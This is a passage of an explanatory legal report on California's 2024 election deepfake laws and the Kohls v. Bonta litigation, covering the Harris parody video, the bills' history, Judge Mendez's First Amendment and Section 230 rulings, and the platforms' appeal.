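# California's election deepfake laws and Kohls v. Bonta

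## July to September 2024: the Harris parody and the three laws

*Kohls v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit over two California laws on election deepfakes, which are audio, images or video digitally made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Assembly Bill (AB) 2839 barred people from distributing deceptive election media, and AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label it. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled that AB 2839 violates the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicts with Section 230, the federal provision that protects online services from liability for what their users post, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The state appealed. By March 2026, both sides had filed briefs on AB 2655 in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page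 of Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

### The video and the posts

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", often showing politicians mocking their own candidacies. In 2024 he had roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube. On 26 July he posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" to both sites. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), described the video as Harris's campaign ad with artificially altered audio. The AI-made copy of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and refers to "four years under the tutelage of the ultimate deep state puppet".

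Kohls mixed the synthetic speech with real recordings of Harris. According to his complaint, as summarised in the California Attorney General’s *Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), he labelled the video a parody and acknowledged that its sounds or visuals were "significantly edited or digitally generated".

Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video the same day. According to the complaint, his post received more than 100 million views. It did not include the label, so viewers would have had to find Kohls's own post to see it. The Associated Press reported at the time that Musk called the video "amazing" but did not mention that it was a parody. He made that clear only two days later.

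Newsom replied on X on 28 July that faking a voice in such an ad "should be illegal". He promised that within weeks he would sign legislation banning it. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *HLLI Sues California to Protect Free Speech Rights of “Mr Reagan”* (2024) reproduces the post. Musk jokingly replied that a renowned professor, whom he had made up, had assured him that "parody is legal in America".

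Newsom and Musk resumed their argument on 17 September, when Newsom signed the bills. He signed them on stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at the company's annual conference in San Francisco, Newsday reported. Newsom then posted on X that he had just made this kind of manipulation illegal in California. Musk posted the video again and told his followers that the governor had outlawed parody. Both posts simplified the law. AB 2839 allowed people to distribute satire that looked authentic if it carried a prescribed disclosure. Whether California could require that disclosure became one of the questions in court.

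### Where the bills came from

AB 2839 and AB 2655 were already before the legislature when Kohls posted his Harris video. Many accounts get the bills' origin wrong by treating the laws as California's answer to the video, as does the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, which wrote that the legislature enacted AB 2839 in response to his videos and other deepfakes. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin introduced AB 2839 on 15 February 2024. The Assembly Committee on Elections published its analysis *AB 2655 (Berman)* (2024) for a hearing on 10 April, more than three months before Kohls posted anything about Harris's campaign, and considered Pellerin's bill the same day. Newsom's July post promising to sign a bill within weeks also suggests that the legislation was already well advanced. Kohls attached timelines of both bills to his complaint, according to the docket in CourtListener's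 *Kohls v. Bonta*.

The video may still have influenced the final text of AB 2839, which changed considerably before it reached the governor. The version that the Assembly Committee on Elections analysed in *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024) exempted satire and parody outright, whereas the signed law exempted them only if they carried a disclosure. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute attributes that change to coordination between the legislature and Newsom's office. In April the bill named television, radio, telephone, text messages and print, and its sponsor described the target as "offline deepfakes". By September it covered Kohls's posts on X and YouTube. On 2 July the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024) still listed the bill as non-urgent, but the signed version took effect at once. None of this proves that the video caused the changes. The approaching November election explains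 the switch to immediate effect well enough, and the successive digests collected by CalMatters show that AB 2655 kept its satire exemption throughout.

The package's predecessor was AB 730, which Berman wrote and Newsom signed in 2019. It replaced a 1998 statute aimed at photoshopped campaign pictures. AB 730 prohibited distributing materially deceptive audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election with actual malice and intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. (Actual malice, a term from libel law, means knowing that something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.) The ban exempted satire, parody, and any recording with a notice that it "has been manipulated." Only the candidate depicted could sue.

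Legislators wrote AB 730 to expire at the start of 2023, then extended it to 1 January 2027. In September 2026 Newsom signed another extension to 2031, according to *Newsom Signs Election Protection Laws Creating Felonies for Ballot Interference* (2026).

By 2024 lawmakers thought AB 730 was too narrow. The Assembly Committee on Elections said, for example, that the law would not apply to a candidate who doctored footage of a rally to make the crowd look bigger, because the footage would not misrepresent the candidate's own appearance, speech or conduct. The law also generally did not cover fakes about ballot measures, or fakes that mentioned no candidate but were meant to undermine confidence in the vote. Pellerin's bill extended coverage to elections officials, elected officials who were not candidates, and voting equipment.

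The organisation behind the 2024 package was the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a project of the campaign group California Common Cause. (In Sacramento a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that promotes it, and the legislator who carries it is its "author".) The sponsor's case for AB 2839 was that disclosure no longer sufficed for the worst disinformation, and that the state had to keep it from circulating at all. In support, legislators cited incidents from several countries:

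- In New Hampshire, shortly before the January 2024 primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A political consultant had paid for it.
- In Slovakia, fake audio of a conversation about rigging the election circulated during a media blackout, which made it hard to debunk.
- In the Republican primary, Ron DeSantis's campaign published AI-made images of Donald Trump embracing Dr. Anthony Fauci, without a disclaimer.

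The robocall is the sponsors' best example because it was a clear attempt to keep people from voting. Unlike Kohls's video, it had no label, could not be taken for a joke, and told voters what to do. Much of the later dispute concerns a statute broad enough to cover both.

The Attorney General of California later cited a database of political deepfakes that listed 114 incidents worldwide in January 2024 and more than 400 by late September. The increase is evidence that political deepfakes were spreading, or at least that researchers were recording more of them, but not that the deepfakes changed votes.

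Opposition came mainly from the technology industry and civil liberties groups. Five trade associations told the Assembly Committee on Elections that AB 2655 wrongly assumed platforms can know whether an item has been manipulated. The committee's staff also had doubts, noting that to decide whether to block a clip, a platform would need to know whether the person shown was a candidate, when the election was, and whether the candidate had really said the words. This is much harder for a write-in candidate in a small town than for a presidential nominee. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that AB 2839 burdened people who merely republished others' material.

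The staff also expected a constitutional challenge and predicted that it would depend on whether the bills were narrowly tailored. They warned that limits that might save the bills in court could also make them less effective against deception. The Assembly nevertheless gave AB 2655 its final approval on 28 August by 59 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. All the bill's listed authors were Democrats, but Common Cause's *Three Bills Addressing Dangers of AI to Elections Pass Assembly Floor* reported that some of the package had earlier received support from both parties.

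### What Newsom signed

The third law, AB 2355 by Assemblymember Wendy Carrillo, required disclosures in political advertising, and Kohls did not challenge it. The table compares the three laws using the state's brief and the signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (Governor of California, 2024).

| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 | AB 2355 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Any person, committee or other entity | Online platforms with at least 1 million California users | Political campaigns that run advertisements |
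| What it requires | Not to distribute, knowingly and with malice, certain materially deceptive election content; satire must carry a disclosure | To remove or label deceptive election content and give users a way to report it | To disclose that an advertisement uses AI-generated or substantially altered material |
| When it applies | From 120 days before an election; up to 60 days after it for content about officials or voting equipment | During set periods before and after an election, starting in 2025 | No election window in the governor's summary |
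| Who enforces it | Recipients of the content, candidates, campaign committees and elections officials, by civil suit | Candidates, elected and elections officials, the Attorney General, and district and city attorneys, by seeking a court order | The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator |

AB 2839 allowed "recipients" of the content, meaning anyone who saw or heard it, to go to court, whereas AB 730 had allowed only the candidate depicted to do so.

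AB 2839 and AB 2655 define "materially deceptive content" in almost the same words, as audio or visual media that someone has digitally created or altered and that a reasonable person would wrongly take for "an authentic record" of what it depicts. AB 2839 expressly excludes minor edits, such as adjusting a picture's brightness or removing background noise. The test is whether the recording is authentic rather than whether its message is true, so the definition can cover a synthetic recording of a candidate reading out accurate statistics but not a genuine recording of the candidate lying. AB 2839 applies only if the content is also reasonably likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in the result.

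AB 730 had also required that the fake leave a reasonable person with a fundamentally different impression than the unaltered original would. That condition works for doctored footage but fits poorly with a fully generated clip, which has no original. This may be why the 2024 definition omits it.

Whether the parody would seem authentic to a reasonable person depends heavily on what that person is assumed to have seen. Someone who reads Kohls's title knows that Harris did not record the narration, but someone who hears ten seconds of it on another account, mixed with real excerpts from her speeches, may not. Satire of this kind often works by sounding authentic for a moment, so a definition based on apparent authenticity will tend to cover some of it.

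### The legal terms

The case against AB 2839 rests mostly on the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. The Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that speech does not lose this protection merely because it is false. The government can still punish some lies, such as fraud and defamation, and California argued that election deepfakes belong in the same class because they cause tangible harm.

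A law is *content-based* if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. For example, a ban on using loudspeakers to discuss candidates is content-based, but a ban on using them after midnight is not. Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional and subject them to *strict scrutiny*, the hardest constitutional test. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Fair elections count as a compelling interest, so the argument over AB 2839 is mostly about whether California could have protected voters with something milder than a ban.

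A mandatory label is milder than a ban, but the First Amendment also restricts *compelled speech*, which means words that the government forces a speaker to include. Satirists have a practical objection too, because a prominent notice identifying a joke as satire can ruin it.

Kohls brought two kinds of challenge to the laws. An *as-applied challenge* contests a law's use against a particular person's speech, here Kohls's videos. A *facial challenge* contests the law as written and can invalidate it for everyone. In free speech cases, a facial challenge succeeds if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, so a court has to work out what the law covers besides parodies, such as robocalls and forged confessions.

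AB 2655 raised a separate issue because it placed duties on platforms. Under *Section 230*, which Congress passed in 1996, an online service is not to be treated as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplied. A state law that conflicts with federal law gives way under the rule of *preemption*, and a judge who finds such a conflict can set the state law aside without deciding any free speech question. AB 730 had avoided this problem with a clause that left platforms' Section 230 immunities untouched.

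### The suit

Kohls sued in the federal district court in Sacramento on 17 September 2024, within hours of the signing. He named Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber as defendants in their official capacities. Kohls argued that AB 2839 and AB 2655 violated the right to free speech under the federal and California constitutions, and were too vague for a speaker to know what they prohibited.

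Only AB 2839 was already in force, and the presidential election was seven weeks away. AB 2655 would not take effect until 1 January 2025. So the next day, Kohls's lawyers asked for a preliminary injunction against AB 2839 alone. The injunction would block enforcement of the law while the case was decided.

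## October 2024 to August 2025: the free speech rulings against AB 2839

Judge John Mendez ruled against AB 2839 twice, provisionally in October 2024 and finally in August 2025. Both times he accepted that election deepfakes were a real danger but thought California's response was too broad. The breadth came from a few phrases in the statute.

### What AB 2839 prohibited

AB 2839 added section 20012 to California's Elections Code. It barred people from knowingly distributing, with malice, an "advertisement or other election communication" that contained materially deceptive content. Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025) reproduces the four prohibitions. They covered fake depictions of:

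- a candidate's words or actions, if the fake was "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate";
- an elections official, if the content was reasonably likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in an election's outcome;
- an elected official, if the content concerned a California election and was likely to have either effect;
- a voting machine, ballot, voting site or other equipment, if the content was likely to falsely undermine confidence.

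"Malice" meant actual malice, the standard AB 730 had also used, rather than ill will. This protected people who shared a fake in good faith, but not satirists, who know their recordings are fake.

Section 20012 (California Legislature, 2024) applied to all four subjects during the 120 days before an election, but only to content about elections officials and voting equipment during the 60 days after. Mendez and the state both described the 60-day period more broadly, as covering everything except candidates.

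AB 2839 allowed any viewer, among others, to sue for damages or an order stopping distribution, even against someone who had only reposted the material. Winning plaintiffs recovered their legal fees. Plaintiffs had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

AB 2839 exempted satire from its ban if it carried the label "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with "video" changed to suit the medium. In a video, the label had to stay on screen the whole time, in letters no smaller than any other text. In an audio recording, someone had to read it aloud at the beginning, at the end and at least every two minutes in between.

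Most of these elements fit the Harris video easily. Kohls posted it 102 days before the presidential election, and it was still online when the law took effect in September. He had made the voice with AI, so he knew that Harris had not said the words. The imitation Harris says she does not "know the first thing about running the country", which could plausibly hurt a candidate if voters believed she had said it. His lawyers thought it implausible that the video had lost her any support by fooling people, but the statute required only that harm be likely.

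The remaining element was whether a reasonable person would take the video for an authentic record. If so, Kohls needed the label, and the word "parody" in his title could not replace the prescribed sentence. His lawyers gave the court a still from the video with the label added at the required size, which filled the frame. Kohls therefore had to cover his video with the label or risk a suit from any viewer.

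### The injunction of October 2024

Mendez granted the preliminary injunction on 2 October, fifteen days after Kohls sued, without hearing oral argument. Kohls had to show that he would probably win the case, that he would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favoured him. Showing that he would probably win largely met the other requirements too, because courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm.

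California compared AB 2839 to defamation law, which the First Amendment permits. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California found the comparison too loose because AB 2839 did not require actual harm and protected a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as reputation. Judge Mendez thought even AI-generated estimates of voter turnout might count as false content that undermined confidence in an election result.

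The state also relied on *United States v. Alvarez*, in which the Supreme Court protected a man's false claim to have received the Medal of Honor but left room to punish lies that cause a "legally cognizable harm". Mendez read that exception as covering only wrongs the law already recognised, such as invasion of privacy, lying to officials about official matters and impersonating a government officer.

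Mendez then wrote that even deliberate lies about the government are protected, citing *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). This was the weakest step in the order. *Sullivan* bars governments from suing for libel against themselves, but it allows an individual official to recover damages for a defamatory lie told with actual malice. Much of AB 2839 concerned lies about individuals. Mendez did not repeat the argument in 2025.

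AB 2839 faced strict scrutiny because it regulated speech based on its political content. Mendez found that *counter-speech*, answering false speech with true speech, was a less restrictive way to protect elections. He quoted Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in *Whitney v. California* (1927) that "if there be time" to expose a falsehood, the remedy is more speech. He also noted that people harmed by a fake could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.

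The satire label requirement failed separately as compelled speech. California wanted the more lenient test that courts use for campaign finance disclosures, but Mendez found that a notice covering the whole screen would fail even that test because it drowned out the message. He did not reject all labels, writing that labelling rules, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster". His reasoning mattered beyond California because eighteen other states had similar statutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Amicus Brief in Support of Neither Party*.

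Only the audio disclosure rule survived the injunction. Neither side had specifically raised it, but Mendez considered a few spoken notices reasonable. It is hard to see what the rule could do alone, however, because the disclosure was a condition for exemption from a ban he had just blocked.

### California's second attempt

The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer and blogger, then joined Kohls as plaintiffs. Rickert had wanted to repost Kohls's videos but did not because of the law. In March 2025 both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial.

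California's best answer to the October order addressed the fear that the government would become the judge of political truth. The Attorney General of California's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) argued that AB 2839 required no such judgment, because it covered only recordings of things that indisputably did not happen. Whether Biden recorded a particular phone message, for example, is a matter of fact, unlike whether he was a good president. The state added that the law was limited to knowing falsehoods, particular subjects and a short period.

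The state's expert was R. Michael Alvarez, a political scientist at the California Institute of Technology who has no connection with the Medal of Honor case. He said people could use free tools to make realistic fakes in seconds and aim them at chosen audiences. In his view, deepfakes could confuse voters, reduce trust in election results and lead some people not to vote. He also called them "sticky" because they continue to influence people who know they are fake, and said they spread too fast for governments to correct.

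The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties research group in Washington, and the Campaign Legal Center (2025) also supported the state. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, written with Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, compared the ban with two kinds of law that courts already accept. It likened a fake elections official announcing the wrong voting date to someone impersonating a government officer, and a fabricated endorsement to *misappropriation*, the unauthorised use of a person's name or likeness for one's own benefit.

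EPIC also gave three reasons why corrections may fail:

- Viewers may be unable to identify the truth. Anyone can check a list of Medal of Honor recipients, but no government could keep a record of everything a candidate has ever said.
- Corrections may come too late. In October 2024 a fake video of someone destroying Pennsylvania ballots drew hundreds of thousands of views from a single post within hours. EPIC also cited a study of Twitter which found that false news reached its first 1,500 people six times faster than true news.
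- Corrections may not reach the people who saw the fake, because platforms tend to show users more of what they already like.

The second point is the strongest because Brandeis's own preference for more speech depended on having time for it, and a fake released the night before an election leaves little time to respond. The Twitter study is weaker support because it measured how far news travelled rather than whether deepfakes changed anyone's mind. EPIC took no position on whether California could apply the law to the plaintiffs' own satire.

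### The 2025 ruling: discrimination and narrower laws

Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs on 29 August. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he found that AB 2839 discriminated by content because it singled out candidates, officials and voting. He found that it also discriminated by speaker, because candidates could post labelled fakes of themselves and broadcasters could word their own disclaimers, while other people could post such material only if it was satire and carried the state's disclaimer.

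Mendez also found *viewpoint discrimination*, treating speech differently according to the opinion it expresses. In his reading, the law punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one. The text leaves room to doubt that reading, because it referred to harm to "a candidate", who need not be the person in the recording, and in a two-person race a fake that helps one candidate can harm the other. Defamation law also punishes only damaging falsehoods, but the plaintiffs cited *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) to argue that a state may punish libel but may not single out libel that criticises political figures.

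Mendez again rejected comparisons with existing law. Fraud requires that someone rely on a lie and be harmed as a result, but AB 2839 required neither. He objected most to the right of any viewer to sue, which he said let "almost anyone" act as a "censorship czar". He also wrote that EPIC had conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than the laws in its comparison, but EPIC had conceded only that the law was broader than misappropriation "in some ways", such as who could sue.

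California did win one step. Mendez held that it had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, relying on Alvarez's evidence and the New Hampshire robocall. But the state also had to use the least restrictive means, and Mendez suggested several narrower laws. California could:

- cover only false speech that actually causes interference with voters, coercion or intimidation;
- cover only provably false statements about matters such as when, where and how to vote;
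- allow only candidates whom unprotected false speech had actually harmed to sue.

It could also leave speech alone and pay for public education about AI, or set up committees to rebut deceptive content.

These suggestions came largely from the plaintiffs' brief, in which Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute warned that a law using such wording might still be unconstitutional. They accepted that California could probably ban a robocall in the governor's voice that gave voters a false polling place, if the state could show that people had relied on the call. Such proof would be hard to get before election day. The narrower laws would also miss some of the worst cases. For example, the fake Slovak conversation about rigging an election did not misstate when or where to vote. A candidate's suit for damages would also come too late to affect the vote.

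### Could corrections do the job?

The plaintiffs' expert, John Ayers, a public health researcher at the University of California San Diego who studies online misinformation, argued in *Declaration of John W. Ayers* that two tools on X already dealt with deepfakes better than AB 2839 would. Community Notes lets users propose corrections to posts and shows a note once contributors with differing perspectives rate it helpful. Grok is a chatbot that users can ask about a post. Elon Musk controls the companies that own both tools. He had shared the Harris video without its label, and X was also suing California over AB 2655.

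Ayers offered substantial evidence for Community Notes. One study of about 285,000 notes found that adding a note cut reposts roughly in half and made posters 80% more likely to delete the post. In a study Ayers co-wrote, 97% of the notes on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. In an experiment with 1,810 Americans, trust was about five percentage points higher for notes explaining why a post was misleading than for simple warning flags.

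However, none of these studies tested election deepfakes. A note can reduce only the reposts that come after it, and the accuracy of published notes does not show how many fakes get one in time. The evidence for Grok was even weaker, because Ayers extended the finding about trust in notes to the chatbot, which does not show whether Grok can recognise a fake. Neither tool would have helped with the New Hampshire robocall, the court's example of the danger, because it arrived by phone.

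Ayers did better when he attacked the state's evidence. Alvarez had cited only three studies of deepfakes' potential impact, all experiments. In one, a fake video of a Dutch Christian politician joking about the crucifixion only modestly affected views of him. Another found that deepfakes were no more persuasive or deceptive than traditional media. Ayers also counted the third against Alvarez, because its deepfake did not deceive participants. But Alvarez also feared confusion and distrust, and that study found that deepfakes left people uncertain, which lowered their trust in news on social media.

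Neither expert could show what happens when a convincing deepfake appears late in a real campaign, so the burden of proof mattered a great deal. Under strict scrutiny, California had to show that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez held that it had offered "no substantial evidence" of this. He treated the experts somewhat unevenly. He accepted Alvarez's claims about voter behaviour, which Ayers disputed, in finding a compelling interest. On corrections he preferred Ayers, but cited a passage about how widely the tools could operate rather than how well they worked against deepfakes. California could not easily demand a trial on these questions, because it had told him that no material facts were in dispute.

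In *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* (2025), Daniel Lyons defended the result for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He highlighted the court's support for counter-speech and thought other lawmakers should follow it. But private companies offer correction tools voluntarily and can weaken or withdraw them, and a state that relies on those tools has little power to stop them.

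### All of the law's uses, or only some?

The state's remaining defence against the facial challenge was *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court sent challenges to Florida's and Texas's social media laws back to the lower courts because they had not considered the laws' full range of uses. EPIC urged Mendez to examine AB 2839 use by use, especially since nobody had ever enforced it. He declined, holding under *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), a trademark case, that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so in every application and is therefore invalid even if it has legitimate uses.

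Mendez added that the unconstitutional uses would outweigh the constitutional ones anyway, but he did not compare them in detail, and he acknowledged that the law could validly apply to some defamation and fraud. So his answer to *Moody* depends heavily on the finding of viewpoint discrimination. If a higher court read "a candidate" to include the rivals of someone a fake portrayed favorably, it might have to make the fuller comparison that EPIC wanted.

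### Did the law cover the Harris video?

In the as-applied challenge, California's arguments left it unclear whether the law covered the Harris video. In 2025 the state argued that the plaintiffs' work was parody, which did not purport to be authentic and so fell outside the law. But on 23 September 2024 the Attorney General of California had told the court that a voter who saw the Harris video could have thought it was real. The two arguments are compatible as general readings of the law. Common Cause, for instance, said that the law left obvious jokes alone and required labels only on parody realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. When Mendez asked at the hearing which kind the Harris video was, the state's lawyer took no position.

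The plaintiffs had a similar difficulty, because they said that an average viewer would see the joke but also that the video appeared authentic enough to violate the law. To reconcile these claims, they argued that content need only "falsely appear … authentic" in some respect. Mendez adopted that reading, but the ellipsis omits the words "to a reasonable person". With those words included, the definition covers less parody than he suggested, though the state's own statement about the Harris video still weakens its case.

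Mendez found that the law covered the plaintiffs' videos and again rejected the label requirement. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He drew on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), which struck down compelled disclosures by charity fundraisers, and *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), about notices that California made pregnancy clinics post. He also cited a Ninth Circuit ruling against a San Francisco warning that would have taken up 20% of a soft drink advertisement, whereas AB 2839's label could take up all of a video.

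The lawyer's silence also helped the plaintiffs show that the law was too vague, a claim Mendez had not needed to decide in 2024. He reasoned that if the state could not say whether its best-known example was illegal, ordinary speakers could not know either. Silence can be a courtroom tactic, and most laws have borderline cases, but Mendez also found the harm test itself vague. A fake of a candidate promising open borders might please that candidate's supporters and repel everyone else, so whether it harms the candidate depends on who sees it.

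### What remained of the labels

California asked Mendez to remove only the font-size rule, so that satirists would still have to label their work but could use a smaller notice. He refused because the remaining rule would apply to jokes but not to fakes meant to deceive. The original law didn't need to require labels on deceptive fakes because it banned them, but without the ban, requiring labels only on satire looked arbitrary.

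In 2025 Mendez also struck down the audio rule, which he had judged by its burden in 2024 and found light. He now called it speaker-based because it appeared in the section on candidates who post fakes of themselves, although the satire exception used the same format. California had no good answer when he asked why the rule singled out certain speakers. He therefore struck down the whole law, but his order protected only the named plaintiffs from enforcement.

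The second ruling leaves much less room for labels than the first, though the two do not flatly contradict each other. Mendez objected that California had not required labels on materially deceptive content "as a general matter", which suggests that a broader rule might avoid the objection that it singles out satire. That rule would still have to pass strict scrutiny, and satirists could still object that even a small label gives the joke away.

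## November 2024 to 2026: X Corp., Section 230 and the appeal over AB 2655

X Corp., which runs X, challenged AB 2655, the law on platforms, in November 2024, shortly before it took effect. Judge Mendez ruled against the law on 5 August 2025 without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment.

### What AB 2655 required

AB 2655 added sections 20510 to 20520 to the Elections Code, and X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) reprints them in full. The law applied to any public website or app that had at least one million California users in the previous twelve months, including social networks, video sites, search engines and advertising networks. These platforms had to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, and they had to remove some of that content and label the rest.

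The removal rule covered the same fakes of candidates and elections officials as AB 2839. For elected officials, it covered only fakes likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome. It applied during the 120 days before an election and, for content about elections officials, the 60 days after. The labelling rule began six months before an election. It covered the same fakes when the removal rule did not yet apply, plus other deceptive content in political advertisements and posts about voting. The label read "This video has been manipulated and is not authentic", and users had to be able to click it for an explanation.

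The removal requirement may not have covered one of the legislature's own examples. The statute's findings mention a fake of the governor's voice telling millions of Californians that their voting site has changed. That message could keep people from voting, but it would not obviously undermine confidence in the election's outcome, which was the test for removing fakes of elected officials. A platform might have had to label the message but not remove it.

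The final text was narrower than some critics suggested. "Candidate" meant someone running for president, vice president, Congress or certain state offices, which excluded the small-town write-in candidate the Assembly Committee on Elections had worried about in April 2024. Local officials already in office still counted as elected officials.

A platform broke the removal or labelling rule only if it knew, or recklessly disregarded, that reported content met the statute's conditions. AB 2655 also exempted satire and parody, without the label that AB 2839 required. So if the Harris video was a parody, X could leave it up unlabelled. But AB 2655 did not define satire or parody, and Newsom had said publicly that the video should be illegal.

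Candidates, elected officials and elections officials could sue a platform if they had reported the content themselves. The Attorney General, district attorneys and city attorneys could sue without having reported it. All of them needed clear and convincing evidence and could seek a court order but not damages.

### One report, from Monday to Thursday

Suppose that three weeks before an election, a candidate for governor finds a fake video of herself taking a bribe. She reports it to a platform on Monday at 9:00.

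- **Tuesday, 21:00 (36 hours):** The platform must have told her what it has or hasn't done about the video. If it has not replied, or she disagrees with its reply, she can sue.
- **Thursday, 9:00 (72 hours):** The platform must have removed the video if it meets the statute's conditions. If the platform reaches that conclusion earlier, it must remove the video then.

The platform must then also remove any identical or "substantially similar" copies that it discovers or hears about.

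These deadlines gave platforms little time to act, but they could still fall after an election. If the candidate reported the video at noon on the Sunday before a Tuesday election, the 72 hours would end on Wednesday, after people had voted.

The platform also has a reason to remove the video even if it is unsure. The candidate can sue if the platform wrongly leaves the video up, but AB 2655 gives nobody a right to sue if it wrongly removes a parody or a genuine recording. Section 230 also protects platforms that voluntarily restrict objectionable material in good faith. The high standard of proof and the absence of damages make lawsuits less threatening, but the platform would still have to pay lawyers to defend a post that may be worth almost nothing to it.

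### Why X Corp. and Rumble sued

The Babylon Bee and Rickert had sued over both laws on 30 September 2024, in a different federal district. X Corp. and the video site Rumble sued as platforms that AB 2655 would regulate. All of these challenges eventually came before Mendez in Sacramento as part of Kohls's case.

Elon Musk owned X and had shared the Harris video, but he was not a plaintiff. AB 2655 put no duties on people who posted videos, so his post was not at issue. Some headlines, such as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, name Musk as if he were a party.

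X Corp. said its users write about 170 billion posts a year. In the first half of 2024 it received 224 million user reports, or about 1.2 million a day. These numbers don't measure how much work AB 2655 would have caused, because they cover all kinds of content, while the law's duties generally began when a Californian reported election content.

Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review material by hand. According to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), Rumble knew of no software that could identify materially deceptive content and would have had to hire more reviewers.

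Both companies also said the law covered at least 866 candidates in 2026, and Mendez accepted the number. But X Corp.'s own breakdown shows that 539 of them are county and city clerks, who are elections officials rather than candidates. That leaves about 330 candidates, assuming two for each office. The mistake makes less difference to the burden because AB 2655 also covered fakes of clerks. The companies' better complaint was that the statute did not define "elected official", which could include hundreds of thousands of people across the country.

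The most persuasive part of X Corp.'s case was its examples of posts that are hard to classify. In August 2024 the account Kamala HQ posted a five-second clip of JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president. He said that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union and "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip ended just before he added that this did not apply to him or Trump. The cut misrepresented his meaning, but he had said every word, so it is unclear whether the clip showed him saying something he "did not do or say", and a moderator would have had at most three days to decide.

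### The ruling of 5 August 2025

Mendez ruled at the end of a hearing and read his reasons into the record. Both sets of challengers quote those reasons in their appeal briefs. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California followed with a formal judgment on 20 August, the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). It is three pages long and refers back to the hearing for its reasoning.

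Mendez based his ruling on Section 230(e)(3), which bars claims and liability under any state law that is "inconsistent with this section". He found that AB 2655 conflicted with two of the protections elsewhere in Section 230.

The main conflict was with subsection (c)(1), the rule against treating online services as the publisher or speaker of other people's posts. Under the Ninth Circuit's decisions in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) and *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a company has this protection if:

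- it provides an interactive computer service, such as a website;
- the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker;
- the information came from someone else.

X and Rumble run websites, and the posts come from their users, so only the middle condition was in dispute. Mendez held that AB 2655 treated the companies as publishers. He reasoned that deciding whether to take down a post is publishing work and that labelling a post is similar to editing it. He held that the reporting rule also treated them as publishers because it depended on the removal and labelling rules.

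Mendez also found that the reporting rule conflicted with subsection (c)(2)(B), which protects services from liability for giving people the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. He reasoned that a reporting system was one of those means, and that California could sue a platform whose system the state considered inadequate.

This second ground is weaker because subsection (c)(2)(B) protects a company for an "action taken" to provide a tool, and a platform with no reporting system has taken no such action. The weakness could matter because the reporting rule has the best chance of surviving separately, since a platform could accept a report, leave the post unchanged, and reply that it had done nothing. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that subsection (c)(1) did not bar a claim based on a duty that required neither monitoring nor removal. Mendez nevertheless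 held that no part of AB 2655 was *severable*, or able to stand without the rest, even though the statute had a severability clause.

The Senate Judiciary Committee had predicted that AB 2655 would "likely" face a challenge under Section 230. The bill Berman introduced in February 2024 included a clause, similar to one in AB 730, that left platforms' rights under Section 230 unchanged. Legislators deleted the clause in March. Keeping it might have prevented the conflict, but probably by making the removal rule unenforceable against the platforms it was written for.

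### The agreement not to enforce the law

The judgment protected only X Corp. and Rumble. Kohls and the Babylon Bee also posted on YouTube, where California could still have tried to enforce AB 2655. They and Rickert had argued that the law violated the First Amendment, and Mendez had not ruled on that claim.

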